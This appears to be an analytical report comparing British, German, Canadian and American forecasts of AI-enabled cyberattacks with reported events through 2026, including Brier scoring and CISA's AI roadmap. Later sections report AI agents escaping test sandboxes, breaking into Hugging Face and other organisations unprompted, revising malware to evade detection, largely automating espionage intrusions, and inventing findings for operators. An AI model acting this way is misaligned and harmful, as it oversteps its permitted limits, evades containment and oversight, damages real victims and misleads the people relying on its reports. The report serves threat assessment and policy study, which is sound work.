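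They thought that generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, would almost certainly help less sophisticated attackers do things they could not do before. This judgment covered attacks of every kind, not only hacking. They also thought it highly likely that criminals would adopt the technology as quickly as the general public. A chart in the paper shows how fast that could be, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million monthly users in two months, compared with nine for TikTok. If they were right, many criminals were already using chatbots when the paper came out.

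The October paper also called it "highly likely" that criminals' use of AI would make crimes including fraud, voice cloning and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated. Three months later the NCSC called AI's contribution to ransomware only "likely", the next term down on the yardstick. The analysts may have become more cautious, or the October judgement may have rested mainly on the easier crimes it covered. Neither document explains the difference.

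The UK Government paper said that AI could help attackers replicate existing malware, but that up to 2025 criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using it to create new kinds. "Less likely" is not a term on the yardstick. It probably means less likely than the crimes in the list, which could be anything from a remote chance to about 80%. The paper also said that experiments in finding software flaws and evading detection were "significantly less mature" than phishing.

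The paper gave a clearer probability for a much larger change. It described generative AI as "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", which on the yardstick means a chance of about 30% that it would. But it did not define full automation. The term might cover both a program that breaks into one badly protected computer without help and a program that can get through a bank's defences, and the first is far easier to build.

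The paper was more open than the NCSC about how fast AI might improve. It said that progress since 2020 had greatly exceeded experts' expectations and was unlikely to slow before 2025. It also said that governments were highly likely to lack full insight into what private companies were developing. Its data on notable AI systems supports this. Companies working alone built 20 of the 21 systems counted for 2022, and universities working alone built none. Spying on criminals and foreign states would not tell intelligence agencies what the next American model could do.

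### Germany's survey of existing tools

Germany's national cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), published *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* on 23 April 2024. The agency said at the time that nobody yet knew how disruptive the new language models would be. While the NCSC had concentrated on the next two years, the BSI first looked for AI tools that attackers could already use and then considered how these might develop.

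According to the agency's press release, reproduced in Silicon Saxony's *BSI: How AI is changing the cyber threat landscape* (2024), language models were already lowering the barriers to cyberattack and increasing its scope, speed and impact. Attackers could write good phishing messages in languages they hardly knew, so checking for spelling mistakes was no longer enough to detect them. The agency saw attackers using the models mainly for social engineering and writing malicious code.

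The BSI's findings on code were more reassuring. heise online's *BSI: AI enables "unprecedented quality" for phishing attacks* quoted the agency as saying that models could write simple malware, but that it had found none that could write advanced, previously unknown malware by itself. No AI could yet find and exploit zero-days independently, and even altering existing malware automatically was mostly a research topic. AI could already help attackers map a target's systems and possible weak points, though well-protected systems usually detected this. Models trained on leaked passwords also guessed new ones more successfully than older dictionary-based programs. A firm like Brackwell Freight, which had failed to update its devices, could not have relied on such detection.

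The BSI knew of no tool that could carry out an attack from choosing a target to getting inside. Its press release called agents that compromise systems completely independently "highly unlikely" in the near future. The passage that heise online quoted calls such agents "unlikely" and describes them as able to compromise "any infrastructure". The difference in likelihood may come from translation, but the two phrases are separate steps on the British yardstick. The word "any" matters even more, because very few human hackers can break into any system they choose, so AI could become extremely dangerous long before it met that standard.

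heise online called the German paper strikingly less alarmist than the NCSC's assessment. The tone was calmer, but the two agencies disagreed less than this suggests. The BSI reported lower barriers and greater impact as things that were already happening, while in January the NCSC had presented the greater impact as a forecast. Both thought phishing the clearest danger, and both doubted that AI would soon replace skilled people in the hardest parts of an attack.

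Both agencies also assumed there would be no breakthrough, but the NCSC ruled out only "transformative AI", which has a very high threshold. Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, said in the Silicon Saxony text that her agency assumed no significant breakthroughs in AI, "especially large language models", in the near future. A sudden large improvement in models' programming ability would contradict Plattner's assumption but not the NCSC's. The German version therefore gave readers a better idea of when to stop relying on the assessment, although Plattner did not say how large an advance would count as significant.

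### Canada and the United States

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) announced its forecast in October 2024 and named AI as one of the trends that would shape threats until 2026. The centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to GCHQ, so it can draw on foreign intelligence and on what it learns from defending government networks. The centre's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* uses secret and public reporting up to 20 September 2024. Unlike the NCSC's assessment, it has footnotes, more than 150 of them, so readers can trace many of its claims.

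Canadian analysts use their own probability scale, which has no gaps between its ranges. "Almost certainly" begins at 90% in Canada and at about 95% in Britain. A 75% chance is "very likely" in Canada but "likely" in Britain. A reader who compares the two countries' phrases without checking the scales may wrongly conclude that their assessments disagree.

The Canadian analysts judged that AI was almost certainly making attacks easier for beginners and improving their quality, scale and precision. Criminals and states were almost certainly using language models for social engineering, and well-resourced states were very likely using AI to sort through the large amounts of data they collected. The NCSC had made a similar judgement about stolen data, but it expected criminals to benefit equally. The main Canadian forecast was that skilled attackers would "almost certainly attempt" to misuse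 AI in new ways over the next two years, including by automating parts of the attack chain. Because it predicted only attempts, the forecast would be correct even if they all failed.

The chapter on AI includes a count of publicly reported incidents in which generative AI caused harm or nearly did: 36 in 2022, 107 in 2023 and a projected 138 in 2024. The increase is weak evidence of growing AI-enabled cyberattack, because the count covers harm in general and would rise anyway as more people used AI and more journalists wrote about it. The chapter contains no judgement about whether models can write advanced malware.

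The Canadian chapter on ransomware does not mention AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported that ransomware incidents in Canada had risen by an average of 26% a year since 2021, and judged that the threat would almost certainly keep growing. It attributed much of the increase to ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group rents its software to others who carry out the attacks. Beginners could therefore take part in ransomware attacks before they had chatbots to help them. The centre also reported that attackers were exploiting newly announced flaws within days, but did not attribute this to AI. By June 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said that the most capable AI models were cutting defenders' time to respond, in some cases to hours.

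American intelligence agencies said even less about AI in cybercrime. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates these agencies, and its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) mainly covers threats over the following year. The assessment is dated 5 February 2024, and ODNI (2024) announced its public release on 11 March. In the passage on disruptive technology, the analysts listed "the development of AI-generated computer viruses" among the possible unintended consequences of AI, along with misinformation and new chemical weapons. They did not say who might develop such viruses, when, or how likely this was.

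The American report's section on cybercrime does not mention AI. Like the Canadian one, it gives other reasons why beginners could join in: cheap online infrastructure that hides its users, and a ransomware business profitable enough to support specialists. Still, the trade publication ExecutiveGov (2024) listed AI-created viruses among the report's highlights. The intelligence agencies gave AI far more prominence two years later, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

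### Agreement and disagreement

The table includes the NCSC's assessment for comparison.

| Assessment | Parts of an attack | Attackers | Period | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aksela and colleagues, Finland, December 2022 | Mostly the early and late stages | Individuals, organised crime, states | Five years for spread to less skilled attackers | Ordinary words | Public research and reported frauds |
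| UK Government, October 2023 | Phishing and copied malware; finding flaws less mature | Criminals, terrorists, activists, lone attackers | To 2025 | British yardstick | Intelligence, research and experts, without references |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Five activities, from reconnaissance to exfiltration | Three classes, by skill and resources | Two years | British yardstick | Secret and public sources, without references |
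| ODNI, United States, February 2024 | AI-generated viruses | Not specified for AI | Mainly one year | None for AI-generated viruses | Combined view of the intelligence agencies |
| BSI, Germany, April 2024 | Phishing, simple malware, passwords, mapping of systems | Attackers in general, including beginners | "Near future" | "Highly unlikely" for full automation | Survey of tools and research |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, October 2024 | Social engineering, data analysis, automation of some stages | Criminals and states | Two years | Canadian scale | Secret and public sources, with footnotes |

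The governments agreed most on social engineering. All except the American one said that AI was already helping phishing or soon would, and the American analysts did warn of deepfakes. The same five assessments predicted or reported easier access to hacking for beginners, though the Finnish researchers expected this to take years.

The British and German assessments reached nearly the same conclusion about malware, that AI could help with simple or copied code but could not yet produce advanced new code. The Americans mentioned AI-made viruses without any such limit. The two British documents predicted that AI would add to the ransomware problem, while the Canadians and Americans explained the growth of ransomware without AI. Both accounts can be true, because a gang can rent its software and also use a chatbot to write its emails, but this makes it hard to attribute any particular share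 of the increase to AI.

The disagreement about automation is partly about definitions. The Canadians expected attackers to try automating parts of an attack, the BSI wrote that AI could already do this, and both the BSI and the British doubted that AI would soon automate an entire attack. Nobody made a forecast about the wide range between partial and full automation. A model might carry out nearly all of an intrusion but need a person's help twice. That would not be full automation, but it would let one skilled criminal attack many more companies.

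### Is agreement among allies independent confirmation?

When several governments reach the same conclusion, the strength of that evidence depends on whether they reached it separately. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each agency judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. One agency's support raises the chance to 80%, and it stays there if four more agencies support the claim only because they relied on the first. If all five worked independently, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1, which is a chance above 99.9%.

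The real agencies fall somewhere between these extremes. Britain, Canada and the United States belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance that also includes Australia and New Zealand. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it tracked cyber threats with partners across the alliance. One intercepted conversation between criminals could therefore have influenced three governments' assessments, and outsiders could not find out. The two British documents came from one government within three months of each other and should hardly count as separate opinions.

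Agencies also read the same public material. The Canadian analysts put ransom payments in 2023 at $1 billion. Press coverage of the NCSC's assessment gave the same figure, probably from the same original analysis. The Finnish researchers took their list of AI's offensive abilities from a 2021 academic paper by Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues.

There are also signs that the assessments were independent. Aksela and colleagues finished before any of the other governments had published, and they worked for a company outside the intelligence services. Germany is not in the Five Eyes, and the BSI drew its conclusions about malware from examining actual tools. The ODNI report used information only up to 22 January 2024, two days before the NCSC published its assessment, although American analysts may have seen a draft. The differences over ransomware also suggest that the agencies did not simply copy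 one another.

Whether the assessments were independent hardly matters for phishing, because anyone could ask a chatbot for a polite email from a supplier and see that it contained no spelling mistakes. Independence matters much more for advanced malware and automated attacks, where the agreement was mostly about capabilities nobody had found. A search of public tools cannot reveal what a foreign intelligence service has built in secret. Classified sources might, but the published documents do not show whether the agencies drew on them for these judgements.

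Secret sources would also have been little help with the risk all the agencies shared, that the next models would be much better at hacking than the current ones. The NCSC and the BSI both assumed that no breakthrough would come, so a breakthrough would make both assessments wrong. The UK Government paper had already conceded that governments would probably not have a full view of what the companies were building.

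## How the forecasts compare with what happened

The British assumption of no breakthrough lasted less than sixteen months. The NCSC's second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, states instead that "technical surprise is likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance, but the forecast does not explain what would count as a surprise. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, presented the document at the NCSC's CYBERUK conference. According to Tech Monitor, he said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment.

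### What the NCSC changed in May 2025

As in January 2024, the analysts expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing methods. They also expected novices to become more capable, though from a low base.

The January 2024 assessment said AI would help attackers most with social engineering, and would give only limited help with finding software flaws and writing exploits. The biggest change in the May 2025 assessment was that it considered flaw-finding and exploit-writing highly likely to be the source of the most significant development. Attackers were already exploiting newly announced flaws within days, and it said AI would almost certainly shorten that time further. It also said skilled groups that could adapt a model or build their own would highly likely get better at finding zero-days.

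The analysts also put less weight on training data, which in 2024 they had treated as the main barrier. They expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, but thought it almost certain that most other groups would use or adapt models that companies had already released. They also thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would work on getting around those models' safeguards and sell the result as a service.

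In the new forecast, the analysts also called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely "to 2027", and wrote that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. In October 2023, the British government had also called AI unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. The stated probability therefore stayed at about 30% while the deadline moved from 2025 to 2027, although the new forecast added the word "advanced".

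### What attackers did with AI

The first evidence from companies, in early 2024, showed modest uses of AI. The five state-linked hacking groups in Microsoft's report used language models as assistants, which was consistent with the NCSC's view that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

A much more serious case became public the following year. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins.

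Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours trying to get into a network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

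Anthropic is the only public source for most of this, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. It also sells Claude to defenders, so a frightening account could help its business. But it also admitted that spies had misused its product for real break-ins, and it reported failures that made the operation less impressive. The broad account is credible, though "80% to 90%" is an estimate of Claude's share of the work, which nobody outside the company has measured.

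In October 2024, the Canadian analysts wrote that skilled attackers would almost certainly try to automate parts of the attack chain within two years. The campaign provided a clear case about eleven months later. The NCSC, also in 2024, expected AI to give highly capable states only "minimal uplift" in lateral movement. That rating may still be right if uplift means being able to do something new, because the group relied mostly on freely available security tools, but it was too low if uplift includes saving skilled people's time.

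By 2026 many more kinds of attacker were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The attackers included a hacktivist, criminals working alone and a Russian espionage operation, each with several victims. Anthropic judged that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled people.

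Anthropic linked the Russian operation to Midnight Blizzard, a known state hacking group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Its AI agents revised its malware whenever security products recognised it. The NCSC had thought in January 2024 that this kind of evasion would require a model trained on good attack code, but the Russian group used a commercial model. Revising existing malware is easier than inventing new malware, but the difference hardly matters to a defender whose filter no longer works.

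Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One suspected affiliate used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This is close to the NCSC's forecast that AI would "likely contribute" to ransomware, although these criminals relied on the threat of publication and Anthropic did not report that they locked any files.

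Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show what attackers usually do. Anthropic also studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarised the results in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The most common use was making offensive tools such as malware, which about 560 of the accounts (67.3%) did.

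This result counts against the January 2024 forecast's emphasis on social engineering but does not refute it, because how often attackers use AI for a task does not show how much it helps them. A company's bans also probably undercount phishing, since a request for malware is easier to recognise than a request for a polite email that is part of a fraud. But the result suggests that the NCSC was right to change its emphasis in 2025. Anthropic also concluded that high-risk attackers now differed from low-risk ones in how well they coordinated AI to carry out an attack, rather than in technical skill. This fits poorly with the NCSC's three classes of attacker.

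### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Only a small set of partners could use it, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had published a 244-page description of the model without putting it on sale, a first for the company.

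Mythos is a general-purpose model, yet it is very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Someone who gained access to it would not need the large collection of attack code that the NCSC thought necessary in 2024.

The NCSC's two-year forecast expired on 24 January 2026, just over ten weeks before Mythos was announced, so its assumption of no breakthrough arguably held for the whole period. The German BSI had assumed no significant breakthrough in language models in the "near future", which has no end date, so it is impossible to say whether Mythos contradicted it. By December 2026 the NCSC was no longer describing gradual change and had published a blog post by Peter Haigh titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

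Anthropic then widened access in stages. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with stronger safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, a restricted version, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 refuses risky hacking requests or passes them to Anthropic's less capable Opus models, while approved defenders and researchers can use Mythos 5.1 more freely.

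Anthropic found no malicious hacking with any Fable or Mythos model up to August 2026, and all the attackers in its hacking cases had used older or weaker models. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may not have needed anything better, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Whichever explanation is right, we can infer little about that summer's attacks from what the spring's most capable model could do.

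### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 an AI model broke into a company with no attacker involved. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its most advanced models in a closed environment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026). An agent built on these models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to achieve the goal of its test. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. In September Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. The magazine expected the news to add to concern about how well AI companies oversee their systems, especially when outside researchers uncover such incidents.

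In response to the news, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and that the company could not reach the third. OpenAI's agent had exploited a zero-day to get onto the internet, whereas Anthropic's models already had internet access because of how the tests were set up.

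Anthropic said that the models it tested had their safety training but ran without the monitoring and filters that it adds for the public. A customer might have had more trouble getting the same models to do this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta and British government researchers made similar disclosures that summer.

These incidents are better evidence of ability than an ordinary test score, because the victims were real organisations with real defences, and at least two of them failed to notice. The incidents should not be counted as criminal or state attacks, because nobody meant to harm the victims.

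### The Five Eyes warning and the number of attacks

On 22 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's disclosure, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, which the NSA published as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The six signatories included officials from the NCSC, the NSA and CISA. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." In January 2024, Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, had called the change evolutionary.

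The statement urges company boards to act, and most of its advice is ordinary, such as installing updates faster, replacing old systems and limiting who can log in. The officials gave no probabilities. CyberScoop took them to mean that the hacking abilities of the best models would become widely available within a year, and noted that they cited no secret sources for this. "Months" could mean three or eighteen, and "fundamentally transforming" has no threshold, so the warning can't be proved wrong.

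By November the expected surge had appeared in the number of software flaws being fixed. Software companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, still saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. He may be right, since every published fix shows attackers where to look on machines whose owners have not installed it.

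The NCSC's own counts do not show a steady rise either. It rated 89 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the year to August 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK*, 2025). The next year the number fell to 80 (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). Incidents that needed the agency's help fell 21%, from 429 to 337, while reports it received rose 6%, from 1,727 to 1,831.

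| NCSC count | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents needing support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

The number of serious incidents is a poor measure of how well attackers use AI, because it also depends on defences, on what victims report and on whether one flaw in a popular product exposes many organisations at once. The rise from 89 to 204 therefore doesn't establish that AI caused the increase the NCSC had predicted. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that more frequent and damaging attacks "will indicate" that attackers were using AI effectively. But serious incidents fell by 61% in 2026, the same year that AI agents spread to many kinds of attacker. By the NCSC's test, attackers would have become worse at using AI that year, but Anthropic's cases show that they became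 better at it.

It is also hard to tell how much of the damage was due to AI. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from a 2025 attack that the NCSC said had helped to hold down national economic growth, but Constantin mentions no role for AI in that attack. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still used familiar methods, and in large organisations 88% of incidents began in one of four well-known ways, including phishing. This supports the NCSC's forecast that AI would improve old methods, but it does not show how many of those attacks involved AI, because phishing emails are counted the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them.

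None of these figures measures AI's contribution. To measure it, investigators would have to record whether the attacker used AI in each incident, which they often cannot know, and then estimate whether the attack would have happened without it.

### How to score a forecast made in words

The table compares seven judgements from 2024 and one from 2025 with the evidence up to December 2026. The numbers in brackets are roughly the middle of the range for each phrase. The BSI did not publish a scale, so its number comes from the British scale.

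| Judgement | Stated probability | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain (0.97) | Serious British incidents rose, then fell | Unknown, because nobody measured AI's share |
| NCSC, 2024: more advanced uses will appear before 2025 | Unlikely (0.30) | First largely automated campaign found in September 2025 | Apparently did not happen |
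| NCSC, 2024: AI will help mainly with social engineering | None | Most banned Claude accounts made offensive tools | Doubtful |
| NCSC, 2024: gains in malware, exploits and lateral movement will stay with capable attackers in the near term | Highly likely (0.85) | Lone criminals and a hacktivist ran AI-driven attacks by 2026 | Disputed |
| NCSC, 2024: easier access will add to ransomware within two years | Likely (0.65) | AI-driven extortion, but no count | Plausible, unmeasured |
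| BSI, 2024: agents will soon break into any infrastructure on their own | Highly unlikely (0.15) | Agents broke into some organisations | Did not happen |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2024: skilled attackers will try new uses, including automation | Almost certain (0.95) | Espionage campaign of 2025 | Happened |
| NCSC, 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely (0.30) | OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face | Disputed |

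A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For an event with a stated probability of 0.30, the score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happens and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Someone who answers "50%" to every question always scores 0.25.

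Each probability word covers a range of percentages, which affects the score somewhat. If fully automated attacks happened, an NCSC estimate of 25% would score 0.56 and an estimate of 35% would score 0.42. The definition of the event matters much more, because the NCSC scores 0.49 on this forecast if the Hugging Face break-in counts as a fully automated attack and 0.09 if it doesn't.

There is a good case that the Hugging Face break-in counts as an advanced automated attack. No person chose the target or approved the steps along the way, so it was automated in the ordinary sense. The agent used a zero-day, which most people would call advanced. The NCSC also wrote about the "development" of such attacks, which could mean that someone only has to show they are possible.

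The case against it is that OpenAI's staff supplied the models, the computers and the goal, and did not intend an attack. The NCSC wrote in its next sentence that skilled attackers would have to remain involved, so its analysts were evidently thinking of criminals and states. In Anthropic's cases, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The event has therefore not yet happened on the reading that best fits the text, and "to 2027" may allow another year for it to happen. But a company would have been badly misled if it took the forecast to mean that AI could not break into a business by itself before 2027.

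The judgement about capable attackers has a similar problem, because it gives no end date for the "near term". If that period ended in January 2026 with the rest of the forecast, the NCSC can argue that most of the clear counterexamples came later. But the judgement had already failed by then if, as seems likely, many beginners were using the since-banned accounts to write malware during 2025.

Five of the eight judgements have both a probability and at least an arguable result. If both disputed cases are decided in the NCSC's favour, the average Brier score for the five is about 0.05, which is excellent. If both are decided against it, the average is about 0.27, slightly worse than answering "50%" every time. The two calculations differ only in how they define "near term", "advanced" and "fully automated".

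Even a clear result would be weak evidence about calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Suppose a reader considers it equally likely that the true chance of fully automated attacks was 30%, as the NCSC said, or 60%. If the attacks happen, the reader should consider the higher figure twice as likely as the lower one, which is a fairly small shift. Ten judgements would not be enough either. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made ten independent predictions at 30% would have a 92% chance of seeing between one and five of them come true.

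The predictions are also not independent. Nearly all of them depend on how quickly general-purpose models improve at programming, so one unexpectedly good model could make several of them turn out wrong at once.

The NCSC's newest forecasts have the same weakness in places. In November 2026 it published a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. In its annual review that month, the agency judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. This is easier to check than a forecast that attacks will generally increase, since a single attack would confirm it. But investigators would first have to agree on what makes malware "AI-powered", and if the term includes any code that a chatbot helped to write, such an attack may already have happened.

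## CISA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence of November 2023

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (CISA, 2023) is a plan for CISA's own staff, meant to cover 2023 and 2024. Other agencies forecast what attackers would do with AI, but the roadmap contains no probabilities and no judgement about which attackers will use AI or when, so later attacks cannot prove it right or wrong. It can only be judged by whether CISA did what it promised and whether the work was useful.

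CISA released the roadmap on 14 November 2023, according to its *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on AI fifteen days earlier, and the roadmap includes several tasks from it.

### What the order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) set deadlines for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, and for other agencies. Each agency responsible for a sector of critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of using AI in that sector within 90 days, and then every year. CISA's director would look for cross-sector risks. DHS had 180 days to incorporate NIST's advice on managing AI risks into guidelines for infrastructure owners. The White House then had 240 days to start making suitable parts of those guidelines compulsory.

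The order also required DHS and the Department of Defense to run separate trials of AI for finding and fixing flaws in important government software. DHS would cover civilian systems and the Department of Defense national security systems. Each had 180 days to complete its trial and 270 days to report the results to the White House.

None of these tasks involved measuring how well a model could hack, which the order assigned to the Department of Commerce. NIST, part of Commerce, had to start work on benchmarks for harmful abilities, including in cybersecurity. Companies building the most powerful models had to report the results of their own safety tests to Commerce, including whether the models could find software flaws and write exploits for them. DHS was only one of several departments that NIST had to consult, so CISA, the civilian agency in charge of cyber defence, had a marginal role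 in model testing from the start.

### The five lines of effort

CISA divided its plan into five "lines of effort" with 24 objectives between them, and suggested how to measure progress on each line.

| Line of effort | Objectives | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI in CISA's own work | 6 | More responsible uses of AI at CISA |
| Assuring AI systems | 6 | More organisations following CISA's guidance on AI software |
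| Protecting critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | 3 | Number of publications and meetings |
| Working with other agencies, other countries and the public | 5 | Share of AI guidance written with partners |
| Building staff expertise | 4 | More AI expertise among staff |

For its own work, CISA promised to list all its uses of AI, write rules for employees who used chatbots, build a secure place to test AI tools and prepare for one of them going wrong. It would also run the flaw-finding trial that the order required.

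"Assuring" AI systems meant checking that they were safe and trustworthy enough to use. CISA promised, in nearly the same words as the order, to assess how AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable. It also promised to write guidance on buying, building and running AI, and to check whether software bills of materials, which list a program's components, covered AI properly. It planned to test whether the usual procedure for reporting flaws to manufacturers worked for AI by taking a flaw in an AI system through it.

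To counter malicious use of AI, CISA would set up JCDC.AI, a group within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the agency uses to plan defences with companies. The agency would also share information about AI-driven threats and publish material on the risks to each sector. It promised to work with others mostly by attending meetings and aligning policies, but also undertook to write security guidance with foreign agencies. To build expertise, it would recruit interns, fellows and permanent staff, and train existing employees in the technology, law and ethics of AI.

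Most of the suggested measures count activity. The third line of effort would look like a success if CISA published twice as many warnings about AI-enabled attacks, even if the number of such attacks quadrupled. CISA called the measures "notional", admitted that effectiveness was difficult to measure, and promised more specific measures in its yearly operating plans.

### How much of the plan concerns attacks that use AI?

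Only three of the 24 objectives come under malicious use of AI, and only one, on sharing information about AI-driven threats, deals entirely with attackers' use of AI. As part of the same line of effort, CISA gave JCDC.AI the job of dealing with threats to AI systems. One of the two results CISA hoped for was that exercises about AI-enhanced attacks would help protect AI systems from manipulation. But rehearsing for phishing emails that criminals have improved with AI does little to stop someone from tricking a company's chatbot.

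CISA saw AI mainly as another kind of software that manufacturers should make secure before they sell it. Harrison (2024), one of the agency's regional coordinators, said in the slide presentation *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI's security risks "echo traditional software risks". He listed four types of risk: attackers' use of AI, leaks of confidential data, dependence on outside suppliers and inputs designed to deceive a model.

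This emphasis made sense because CISA could advise a power company on how to install AI but had no influence over which chatbot a criminal used. Installing updates promptly and strictly limiting who can log in also help against attackers whether or not they have AI, and the Five Eyes agencies were still giving much the same advice in June 2026. The plan's weakness was that it assigned nobody at CISA to track how good the models themselves were at hacking, so the agency would have to learn of any rapid improvement from someone else.

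### The sector assessments and the guidelines of April 2024

CISA sent the other agencies a template for their risk assessments in late 2023, and they all met the January 2024 deadline. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 official critical infrastructure sectors and one for elections. DHS drew on them for its *Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*, which it announced on 29 April 2024, according to the trade publication SC Media. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said her agency had led the drafting.

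The guidelines sort risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in the design or installation of AI. All three could affect Brackwell Freight, the invented haulage company, since transport is one of the 16 sectors. Criminals might use a chatbot to write a convincing email to its accounts clerk. An intruder might tamper with its route-planning model and send lorries to the wrong depots. The same could happen without an attacker if somebody had set the model up badly.

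The guidelines tell owners to manage these risks in four steps taken from NIST's advice: govern, map, measure and manage. They also cover the benefits of AI. The agencies had found more than 150 useful applications, which CISA grouped into ten types, such as forecasting, automation and physical security. Most sectors were using AI for work they had already partly automated. The agencies consistently expected AI to help attackers extend and improve their existing methods, as the NCSC had predicted in January.

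That agreement carries little weight because the assessments had serious gaps. In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2024), Congress's watchdog, checked all 17 for six basic parts of a risk assessment.

| Part of the assessment | Assessments that covered it fully |
|---|---|
| Explaining the method | 15 of 17 |
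| Identifying uses of AI | 17 of 17 |
| Identifying potential risks, including how likely they are | 0 of 17 |
| Measuring the level of each risk | 0 of 17 |
| Identifying ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 |
| Matching those ways to particular risks | 0 of 17 |

Only one of the American sector agencies' assessments considered how likely its risks were, whereas the NCSC gave probabilities, some of them vague. Without likelihoods, an owner cannot tell which risk to deal with first. Suppose a water company faces a 40% annual chance of losing $50,000 to an AI-written fraud and a 0.1% annual chance of sabotage costing $10 million. The expected cost is $20,000 a year for the fraud and $10,000 for the sabotage, but a list ranked by damage alone would put sabotage far ahead.

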